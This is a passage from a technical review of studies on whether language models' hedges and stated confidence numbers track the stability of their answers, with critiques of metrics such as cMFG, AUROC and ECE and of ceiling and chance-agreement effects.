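Some replies are hard to score on any scale. "Either 1961 or 1962" contains no hedge word, but it isn't a firm answer. The judge prompt from Yona and colleagues splits a similar example into two statements, each with a decisiveness of 0.5. If the model's samples are evenly divided between the two years, the reply is perfectly faithful. If nine out of ten samples give 1961 and the other gives 1962, the stabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 away from the decisiveness score, and faithfulness drops to 0.6. That seems fair, because the reply doesn't show that the model gives 1961 much more often.

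A refusal such as "I don't know" contains no claim to score. Yona and colleagues' judge gives it a placeholder decisiveness of 1, but they exclude it from the results. Tao and colleagues told their human raters to give it a confidence of 0, which they include in the AUROC but not the ECE. Leaving refusals out ignores a model's clearest admissions of uncertainty. Counting them as zero lets a model earn a good AUROC by refusing the right questions, even if the hedges in its answers are uninformative. The choice matters more when a prompt encourages caution. In Yona and colleagues' tests, refusals rose from about 1% of replies with the plain prompt to 10% when the prompt asked for hedges.

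Polite hedging is a harder problem, because decisiveness measures how an answer is worded and can't distinguish politeness from uncertainty. The same judge prompt gives an "I think" answer a decisiveness of 0.8. If a model says "I think Paris is the capital of France" only to be polite, and would say Paris every time, its faithfulness is therefore 0.8. An answer with the same wording and a stability of 0.8 would get a perfect score.

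### A private meaning for "probably"

All of this scoring relies on how humans interpret confidence words, and a model might use those words differently. If it says "perhaps" whenever its answers are 90% stable and "probably" whenever they are 60% stable, a human reader would misunderstand it, but anyone who knew which level of stability each word corresponded to could still interpret it correctly. Two studies have tried to work out such mappings.

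Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, define the confidence of a marker, such as "fairly certain", as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. GPT-4o used that phrase in 31 answers on one set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 were right, so the phrase's confidence on that set is about 65%. They calculated these values for seven models (five open ones of 7 to 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) on the training questions of seven datasets, then tested them on new questions.

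Within a dataset, the values worked fairly well, with an average calibration error of 8 points. On a different dataset, the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for numbers that the models stated directly. The order of the markers also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 and only 0.37 for the best model. Requiring at least 100 uses of each marker instead of 10 left the average at 0.21, so rare markers don't explain the low correlation.

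Mistakes that a model repeats consistently lower a marker's accuracy without making the model less certain. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid this problem by scoring each marker by the average stability of the sentences that contain it, measured by how often fresh samples contradict them. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3, on 11 datasets. The prompt asked models to use at most one marker per sentence when they were uncertain, and they treated sentences without a marker as a separate category. They then used seven measures to describe the consistency of the resulting dictionaries, which map each marker to its score.

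| Measure | What it tests | Range over 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain error | Do a marker's values hold for new questions from the same dataset? | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Cross-domain error | Do they hold for another dataset? | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation between datasets | How much does one marker's value change from dataset to dataset? | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between markers | How far apart are different markers within a dataset? | 0.08 to 0.29 |
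| Rank correlation | Do markers keep their order across datasets? | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy | Are markers worth more on datasets where the model is more accurate? | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation with faithfulness | Are they worth more where the model's hedging is more faithful by human readings (a score called cMFG)? | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Both measures of variation are standard deviations divided by the mean. A consistent private language would have little variation between datasets and a lot between markers. In 12 of the 13 models, however, a marker's value varied more between datasets than values varied between markers within a dataset. This also makes the low in-domain errors less impressive, because if nearly every marker has about the same value, using a single value for all of them would predict almost as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the smallest in-domain error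 and was tied for the least variation between markers.

The rank correlations look much better, at 0.68 or more in 11 of the 13 models, but much of that comes from the category of sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed that category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Among the five models in their main comparison, only Qwen3-1.7B's correlation stayed high, at 0.78. So the models' rankings are partly stable, but most of that stability comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The order of "probably", "likely" and "I think" is much less stable.

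The objection is right in principle, and a dictionary made for one model and one kind of question has some value. But hedges still don't work as a general signal, because their meanings change with the task. The correlations with accuracy suggest that these meanings partly follow the task's difficulty. Prompting may not fix this. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the differences between markers got smaller in all four.

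### Rewording, changed answers and unreadable replies

Stating confidence as a number avoids having to translate words into probabilities, but the number must stay the same when only the wording changes and move when the answer's meaning changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families.

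To measure robustness to rewording, they gave each model ten versions of the answering instruction and calculated the standard deviation of its confidence across prompts that led to equivalent answers. The score is 1 minus the average deviation. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and works, so it typically moved by one or two percentage points. Meyer and colleagues saw larger shifts, perhaps because they reworded the request for confidence itself.

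Xia, Ulmer and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence changes when its answer changes. They drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the difference in confidence between the most common answer and the least common one, then subtracted the difference between answers that meant the same. Verbal confidence scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, so a model that says it is 90% sure of "1961" would tend to say something close to that for "1962". Because the formula uses absolute differences, the score also rises when the rarer answer gets the higher confidence. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and reading the probability of the token "True", scored better (0.18 and 0.25).

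A confidence score that ignores the answer will always be robust, so robustness means little without sensitivity. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues show this in a simulation. Each question has a difficulty d, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and every answer to it is right with probability 1 − d. The simulated estimator always gives 1 − d, whatever the answer. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 are both excellent, but its sensitivity is zero. A model that only estimates a question's general difficulty could therefore pass the usual tests of calibration and discrimination.

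Real models can fail those tests too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* asked for confidence in a follow-up call and tested each model with five versions of the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were right only 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability. Every model was still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. These results don't show a general property of small models, because on four easier tasks stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse.

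Those averages leave out prompt versions for which a program could find a number in fewer than 80% of replies. Under one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in under 5% of replies on three of the five datasets, and in as few as 0.2% on one. On most other prompts it passed the 80% mark. An overall average of 60% to 70% would hide that one prompt had failed almost completely. Missing numbers can also bias the remaining data. In Cacioli's trivia test, 18.8% of right answers had no readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones.

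### Ceiling effects

Confidence and stability must both vary to be correlated. If a model states 100% for every answer, its confidence can't correlate with stability, however much stability varies. Near-constant confidence scores can also keep the correlation low. Suppose stability is spread evenly from 0 to 100% over many questions, and a model states 50% confidence on the 3% of questions with the least stable answers and 100% on the rest. It never ranks a less stable answer above a more stable one, yet the correlation is only 0.30. If it had stated 50% for the less stable half and 100% for the more stable half, the correlation would have been 0.87.

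Cacioli tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. The models gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of readable answers, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a number below 50. AUROCs were slightly above chance, from 0.53 to 0.68, because the few lower scores fell more often on wrong answers. Rescaling can't separate answers that received the same number. The models may still register differences that this format doesn't show. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' scores for each question, the averages correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty.

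High confidence scores can still rank answers well if they differ slightly, but models, including larger and newer ones, mostly state a handful of round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini stated exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. The AUROCs still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so a few distinct values can rank answers usefully if the model gives higher values to answers that are more likely to be correct.

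Changing the scale can help a little. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model. They divided how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by how well it could have, given the model's performance, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread out the models' scores, which stayed near the top.

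Clustered scores can also create misleading patterns. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found 90 cases of excessive hedging but only 9 of false certainty when it split both confidence measures at 0.5. In eight of its nine test conditions, the adjusted verbal scores never reached 0.5, so false certainty could hardly occur. Without the cutoff, the average difference between verbal confidence and the behavioural measure was close to zero. Cacioli suggests checking for such problems before computing anything else, and rejects a set of scores if it has fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of the scores fall on the same side of 50.

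## How closely verbal confidence follows answer stability

The most direct way to test the link is to rate how sure a model sounds, measure how stable its answer is, and compare the two. Studies that do this usually find weak agreement, but how weak it appears depends heavily on how agreement is scored. One widely used score can indicate reasonable agreement even when a model hedges every answer equally.

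### Assured answers to uncertain questions

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used 932 questions from PopQA and a similar number from Natural Questions, which collects real users' queries. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 20 more samples. They then compared the answer's decisiveness with its confidence, which is the share of samples that don't contradict the answer. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two.

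When the prompt asked only for a full answer in at most one sentence, none of the five models hedged, although their sampled answers often disagreed. On PopQA, even the models' highest average confidence was about 0.8.

A plain average of the faithfulness scores can hide this problem. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so the faithfulness of each answer equals its stability. Suppose such a model gives 80 answers with a stability of 1.0 and 20 with a stability of 0.2. Its mean faithfulness is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84, which seems good for a model that sounds equally sure of everything. Another model that never hedges, but gives 20 answers with a stability of 1.0 and 80 with a stability of 0.2, scores only 0.36. Both models sound equally sure, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from how stable their answers are.

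Yona and colleagues therefore prefer a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which gives every level of confidence the same weight. They sort the answers into ten equally wide bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the bands. The example has only two levels of confidence, so both models score (1.0 + 0.2)/2, or 0.60. A model that never hedges and has answers in all ten bands scores about 0.5, the paper's baseline.

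With the plain prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to answer less specifically when unsure made no real difference (0.51 to 0.54). Telling them to hedge when unsure helped some models and produced the highest score, 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. When Yona and colleagues added four worked examples to the hedging instruction, Gemini Ultra's score fell to 0.53, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 0.58 to 0.63. On Natural Questions, no model scored above 0.59 with any prompt.

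### What constant hedging would score

A cMFG of 0.70 looks like a modest step from the baseline towards a perfect 1, but a model can reach it without using any information about its own stability. Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness, d, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average distance between d and the confidence is (d² + (1 − d)²)/2, so

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2 = 0.5 + d(1 − d)

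This equals 0.5 only if the model always sounds certain that its answer is right, or always certain that it is wrong. Any other constant level of confidence gives a higher value.

| How the model words its answers | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Puts "I think" before every answer | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Picks a level of certainty at random | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
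| Sounds 50% sure of every answer | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Matches its wording to its confidence | same as confidence | 1.00 |

Yona and colleagues state that a random level of decisiveness also gives a cMFG of 0.5. That is true if the level is always either 0 or 1, chosen at random, but not if it can be anything in between. A model that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75, which is higher than Gemini Ultra's 0.70. So a cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 can't show by itself that a model's hedges follow the stability of its answers.

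Checking whether decisiveness rises with confidence gives better evidence. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best combinations of model, prompt and question set, and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some unstable ones without hedging. This supports their conclusion that the models expressed their uncertainty poorly, which the cMFG scores alone would not.

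A perfect score is also unattainable in practice, because 20 samples give only a rough estimate of stability. If an answer's true stability is 0.7 and the model's wording conveys exactly 0.7, the estimate will be off by about 0.08 on average, so the expected faithfulness is 0.92.

In their 2026 paper on metacognition, Yona and colleagues write that current leading models typically have a cMFG of 0.5 to 0.7, which they take as a sign of weak alignment. They give no data for this range and don't name the models, so it is limited evidence about frontier models in 2026. A model that hedges every answer equally could also score anywhere in this range.

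### Prompts that ask for hedges

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the same score to 16 models and ten sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics and science. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set, once with no request to hedge and once with each of four short requests.

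Their measure of confidence differs somewhat from answer stability as defined above. They collected the 20 comparison answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing at random. An improbable text can then count as much as a probable one, whereas random sampling would produce the probable one more often. They also counted a comparison answer that neither supported nor contradicted the original as half a contradiction.

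They checked their decisiveness scores more thoroughly than the 2024 study did. On 300 answers with added hedges, their scores had a correlation of 0.67 with average human ratings of the same hedges, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 study's scoring setup. That low correlation is another reason to give little weight to small differences between the 2024 study's results.

Without a request to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With the best prompt for each set of questions, the averages ranged from 0.50 for Tulu 3 70B to 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores slightly inflates these averages. In a regression on all 800 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the four requests to hedge raised cMFG by nearly equal amounts, and larger models did only slightly better. The regression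 explained 37% of the variation in the scores.

Some cMFG scores are too low to describe faithfulness across the full range of confidence. Even a model that always chose the wording furthest from its confidence would score about 0.25 if its answers were spread evenly over that range. But when not asked to hedge, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, and Tulu 3 70B scored 0.13 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores this low are possible only if some confidence bands contained no answers. The cMFG therefore still depends partly on where a model's confidence lies, a dependence it was designed to correct. For reasoning models, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a version whose bands hold equal numbers of answers and cover only the range of confidence the model uses.

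For each model, Liu and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across question sets and prompts. The correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.65) and an early training stage of Tulu 3 8B (0.40). Most models therefore didn't sound less sure on question sets where their answers were less stable. Because the correlations compare averages, they can't show whether a model hedged its less stable answers within a set.

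More elaborate prompts brought small gains. On three sets of factual questions, Liu and colleagues tested 12 strategies with five models, adding each strategy to a simple request to hedge. Worked examples with written-out reasoning raised cMFG by 0.02 to 0.08 in all five models. Asking a model to answer and then revise its answer helped some models but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 0.58 to 0.53.

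The method that gives *MetaFaith* its name worked better. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a standing instruction that describes the model being tested as highly aware of its own certainty and includes examples of hedging language. This instruction raised a model's average cMFG across the ten question sets by up to 0.30 compared with no request to hedge, and by up to 0.24 compared with the simple request. To see which part of the instruction mattered, Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and tested four models on PopQA.

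| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples of hedges account for between half and about three quarters of each model's gain. The description of self-awareness raised every model's score further, but no score in the table exceeds 0.75, which a model would get by sounding 50% sure of everything. The instruction may have made the models hedge more on all their answers without making their hedges follow stability more closely. This would fit Liu and Cohan's earlier finding that similar instructions reduced the differences between a model's hedges. Human judges preferred the *MetaFaith* answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time,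 but that doesn't show whether the hedges follow stability. Training produced slightly higher scores, from 0.76 to 0.80, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*.

Liu and colleagues also report that methods for improving calibration can harm faithfulness, but the evidence is mixed. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence scores to match accuracy on a set of practice questions, raised cMFG in eight of 16 tests and lowered it in five. With SAR, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, every score fell to between 0.10 and 0.17. But because SAR is a way of estimating confidence, the fall may reflect a change in how confidence was measured more than a change in the models' wording. A third method, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering, gave scores of 0.17 to 0.29.

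### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Correlation avoids the main weakness of cMFG, because a model that always hedges equally can't produce a correlation. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correlated stated confidence scores with two internal measures in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Most have 3 to 14 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and 14 are instruction-tuned.

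Eight of the ten tasks were classification tasks, in which the models picked from a fixed list of options. They included judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and answering MMLU questions, with up to 200 questions per task. The models gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10 in the same reply. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the options' token probabilities to add up to one, then compared the probability of the chosen option with the stated score.

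They didn't resample these answers, but at temperature 1 the probability of a single-token answer is also its expected stability, ignoring replies outside the list. The classification results therefore compare stated confidence with predicted stability.

Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probability correlate much more strongly across settings than within them, where a setting is a combination of model, task and prompt. When they averaged each measure within each setting, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Across the individual questions within each setting, the correlation averaged only 0.135. With a correlation that small, a straight-line prediction from one measure explains less than 2% of the variation in the other.

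For example, suppose a base model gives confidence scores of 6 and 5 to two answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, while an instruction-tuned model gives scores of 9 and 8 to answers with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95. Each model gives its higher score to the less probable answer, but the averages still rise together because the instruction-tuned model has the higher average on both measures. In the real data, instruction-tuned models also generally had higher averages on both measures, which accounts for much of the 0.48 correlation between averages. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

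Despite this split, the results for individual questions don't show that instruction tuning destroys the link. In matched comparisons, the within-setting correlation averaged 0.17 for instruction-tuned models and 0.12 for base models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Both correlations are low, and this question-level link is what a user needs to decide which of a model's answers to check. The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was clearly less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.29 compared with 0.19 for the base models.

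Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the link is stronger on easier tasks. To compare tasks with different numbers of options, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of options. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.4 with two options and 0.6 with four. Across the eight tasks, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability rose with normalised accuracy, with a slope of 0.36. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.84 to 1.56, so the data are compatible with a strong trend in either direction.

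Leaving out one task, Ruin Names, raised the slope to 1.07, with an interval that just excluded zero (0.08 to 2.06). The task asks which misspelling of a film or artist's name is funny. The models did badly on it, yet their stated confidence followed their token probabilities fairly well. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the result without Ruin Names as a secondary check, because dropping the worst-fitting of eight tasks can easily create a trend.

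They also fitted a separate slope for each combination of model and prompt. Thirty of the 45 slopes were positive, more than chance would usually produce, but their average was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.22. The slopes also aren't independent evidence, since they come from the same eight tasks. The study therefore leaves the effect of task difficulty uncertain, and it provides even less evidence about the difficulty of individual questions.

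Irrelevant changes to the prompt had a clearer effect. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or nonsense before the task, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." All three kinds of text raised the average stated confidence, which started at 8.4 out of 10, and praise raised it most, to 8.8. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13 with praise, 0.15 with criticism and 0.18 with nonsense. Asking the models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities didn't increase the correlation, which was 0.22, not significantly different from the original 0.27.

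### Stated numbers and semantic entropy

For the other two tasks, the models wrote free-form answers, and Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of token probabilities. They drew five answers per question, grouped them by meaning and averaged the five stated confidence scores. They reversed the sign of the entropy, so a positive correlation means models stated higher confidence when their answers varied less. The results cover ten pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families.

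| Task | Model type | Average correlation | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Base | 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Instruction-tuned | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.59 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | Base | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | Instruction-tuned | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.25 |

In the study, instruction-tuned models show the strongest sign of a link on trivia, where the correlation is about three times the average for classification. The highest correlation, 0.59, came from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. But a model could produce a similar correlation by judging only how obscure each question looks.

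The instruction-tuned model had the higher correlation in nine of the ten pairs on each task. Part of that advantage may come from the prompts, in which the example answers had random confidence scores. A base model mostly continues the pattern in its prompt, so it may have learned from the examples to state confidence scores unrelated to the answers.

Five samples give only a coarse estimate of entropy. As written, the study's formula also uses the total probability of the sampled wordings without rescaling it. Because a long text has a lower probability than a short one, the formula can give a long answer a high entropy even if all five samples mean the same thing. The correlations may therefore partly reflect answer length.

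Zhang and colleagues compared the two internal measures in one model, the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B, using the classification tasks and two prompts. Stated confidence correlated positively with token probability in 15 of the 16 tests and negatively with reversed entropy in 11 of the 16. On one language task, the correlations were 0.82 with token probability and −0.20 with reversed entropy.

This contrast is smaller than it looks because the measure of stated confidence also changed. For the entropy comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the model rate every option separately, then averaged the ratings. A model that firmly prefers one of four options should rate that option high and the others low, so its average rating will be low even though its entropy is low. A negative correlation is therefore not evidence that the model misjudged its own answer.

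### How much the spread of scores explains

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the variation in their results to the spread of the stated scores. In two model updates, the average correlation between stated scores and token probability changed in the same direction as the spread. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13, and the standard deviation of the stated scores rose from 1.16 to 1.32 points in the 8-billion-parameter base models. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and the standard deviation fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points in the 14-billion-parameter base models.

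They ran regressions on 363 settings from the classification tasks to test the idea more widely. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with each predictor while the others stay fixed. The 28 predictors included the average and spread of the stated scores, the average and spread of the token probabilities, accuracy, the task, and the model's family, version, size and type. Together, the predictors explained 50% of the variation in the correlation between stated confidence and token probability, 57% in the distance between the two measures, and 64% in a version of ECE that replaces accuracy with token probability.

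A one-point increase in the standard deviation of the stated scores was associated with a 0.04 increase in the correlation, but also with a 0.08 increase in the distance. More varied scores can therefore rank a model's answers better and still be further from its token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spread and average of the scores matter more than facts about the model such as its family and size. This is a fair summary for distance but not for the correlation. For distance, the standardised coefficient, which puts predictors on a common scale, was 0.78 for spread and almost zero for size. For the correlation, it was 0.19 for both, and ten billion more parameters went with a correlation about 0.11 higher. The correlation was also 0.16 lower on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, than on CoLA, a test of grammar.

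Some of the effect of spread is close to arithmetic, since scores that hardly vary can't follow anything. Controlling for spread can also hide the influence of training. If instruction tuning compresses a model's scores, and the compression weakens the correlation, the regression will attribute the weaker correlation to spread and make tuning look unimportant. The 363 settings reuse the same models and tasks, so the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Because each data point is a whole setting, the regression can't separate a model's own uncertainty from the difficulty of particular questions.

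Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to the user. On this reading, a model has a detailed internal signal but states the same number for many different values of it. If a model states 9 whenever its token probability is between 0.6 and 1, the user can't tell a shaky answer from a firm one. A wider range of stated scores preserves more of the signal, though the scores may still be too high overall.

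Compression alone is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.135. In the earlier example of ceiling effects, a model with only two stated scores could still reach a correlation of 0.87. The correlation would fall to 0.135 only if the model gave the lower score to about 0.6% of its answers. The four base models in the comparison of updates gave more varied scores than such an uneven split would normally produce. Something else is probably weakening the link, such as noise in the stated scores or influences unrelated to the token probabilities, like the praise and nonsense in the prompt experiment.

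In larger instruction-tuned models, verbal confidence follows answer stability poorly partly because token probabilities often bunch near 1, which leaves little variation for the stated scores to follow.

Verbal confidence could carry useful information even if it is a poor signal, and Zhang and colleagues tried to show this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. They drew 16 answers to each classification question and took a vote. A simple majority was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when answers marked "very confident" counted for more, and to 78.3% when each answer was weighted by its stated confidence from 0 to 10. But they asked the model to state its confidence only for the weighted votes, and the request itself may have changed its answers. A fairer comparison would count the same 16 answers with and without the weights.

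The lossy-channel reading also assumes that the internal signal helps produce the stated number, which correlations can't establish. A model that based its number only on a question's general difficulty could show the same weak correlation.

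## Factual recall, reasoning and multiple choice compared

In the instruction-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, stated confidence followed semantic entropy moderately well on trivia, but barely at all on questions about a passage. Results like these suggest that the link depends on the kind of problem. But kinds of problem also differ in difficulty and in how many answers they allow, and either difference can change the statistics even if the model's self-assessment is equally good.

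### How answers go wrong

When a model can't recall a fact, it often gives one of several plausible names. Asked who directed an obscure film, it might name a different director in each sample, so its answers are unstable. The unfamiliar title also indicates that the question is hard, so verbal confidence may fall too.

Errors of recall can also be stable, like the answer "Sydney" in the earlier example. Tan and colleagues found that such errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a stable error. This may be partly because Llama is larger and recalls more facts correctly, so it has fewer errors to share.

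A model that uses a faulty method can get a calculation wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then takes another 20% off the reduced price. The coat now costs £48, but a model that adds the two percentages will get £44 in every sample. This wrong answer is stable, and the working looks tidy enough to support high confidence. A slip in arithmetic may instead give a different number each time. The wording of the question gives little sign of which kind of error a model will make.

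Multiple choice adds a list of possible answers, which makes samples more likely to agree by chance. The list can also affect confidence. If a model wrongly calculates £44 and the options don't include it, the model has a reason to check its working. If the test writer has included £44 as a trap, finding it there seems to confirm the mistake.

### Agreement by chance

If a model picks at random among K equally likely options, a fresh sample has a 1/K chance of agreeing with any given answer, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Zhang and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that chance equals 0, and the same rescaling can correct agreement for the number of options. An agreement of 50% becomes 0.33 with four options and 0 with two, where it gives no evidence that the model prefers either answer.

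Guessing also limits how well any confidence score can rank answers, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. To calculate the limit, Althoubi assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly. If its accuracy is a and its chance of guessing right is c, it knows the answer to a share k = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. Known answers make up k/a of its right answers, and an ideal score ranks all of them above the wrong ones. The other right answers are lucky guesses, which such a score ranks above a wrong answer only half the time. The limit is therefore

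highest AUROC = k/a + ½(1 − k/a)

The next table applies these formulas to a few answer formats. The third column gives the average share of the most common answer in ten guesses, which chance again raises above 1/K.

| Possible answers | Chance agreement | Share of the most common of ten guesses | Highest AUROC at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 25% | 42% | 0.93 |
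| 10 | 10% | 27% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore close to the limit on true-or-false questions and well below it on open-ended ones. In Althoubi's results for Gemma 3 12B on the four-option GPQA, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605. But the model's accuracy was 38.6%, so the formula implies that 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses and that no score could have had an AUROC above 0.735.

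Real models, however, repeat their errors on multiple-choice questions far more often than the short list of options would explain. If errors were random picks from the wrong options, two errors on the same question would match a third of the time on GPQA and a ninth of the time on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. For Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off, Althoubi found that they matched 65% and 60% of the time. On three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, they matched 14% to 38% of the time. Some wrong options may be especially tempting, and Ding's test with shuffled options suggests that their position also affects which one the model picks.

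Ding compared GPQA with AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Model | Test | Average agreement | Majority answers that were right | Correlation of agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 76% | 40% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 39% | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 82% | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 46% | 24% | 0.52 |
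| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 89% | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

All three models gave much more consistent answers on GPQA than on AIME, but their consistency predicted correctness less well. Chance agreement explains little of the gap in consistency. Adjusting for four options lowers GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA only from 89% to about 85%, still far above its 46% on AIME. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiple choice.

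### An audit of recall and reasoning

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, an audit from October 2026, compares recall with reasoning without the complication of multiple choice. The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and pass marks. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model.

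Three question sets tested recall: PopQA questions about the most popular fifth of its subjects, PopQA questions about the least popular fifth, and SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning: GSM8K (school arithmetic), easy problems from MATH (competition mathematics), and hard problems from MATH. Pairing each of five models with each question set gave 30 "cells" of 500 questions each. The researchers used 60% of the questions in each cell for training probes, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

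They compared verbal confidence in three formats, agreement among ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and a probe of the pre-answer state. The probe was trained to predict whether the ten answers would vary more than usual for that cell.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Verbal confidence is consistent across formats, with correlations of at least 0.60 | Failed: the correlations were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247 |
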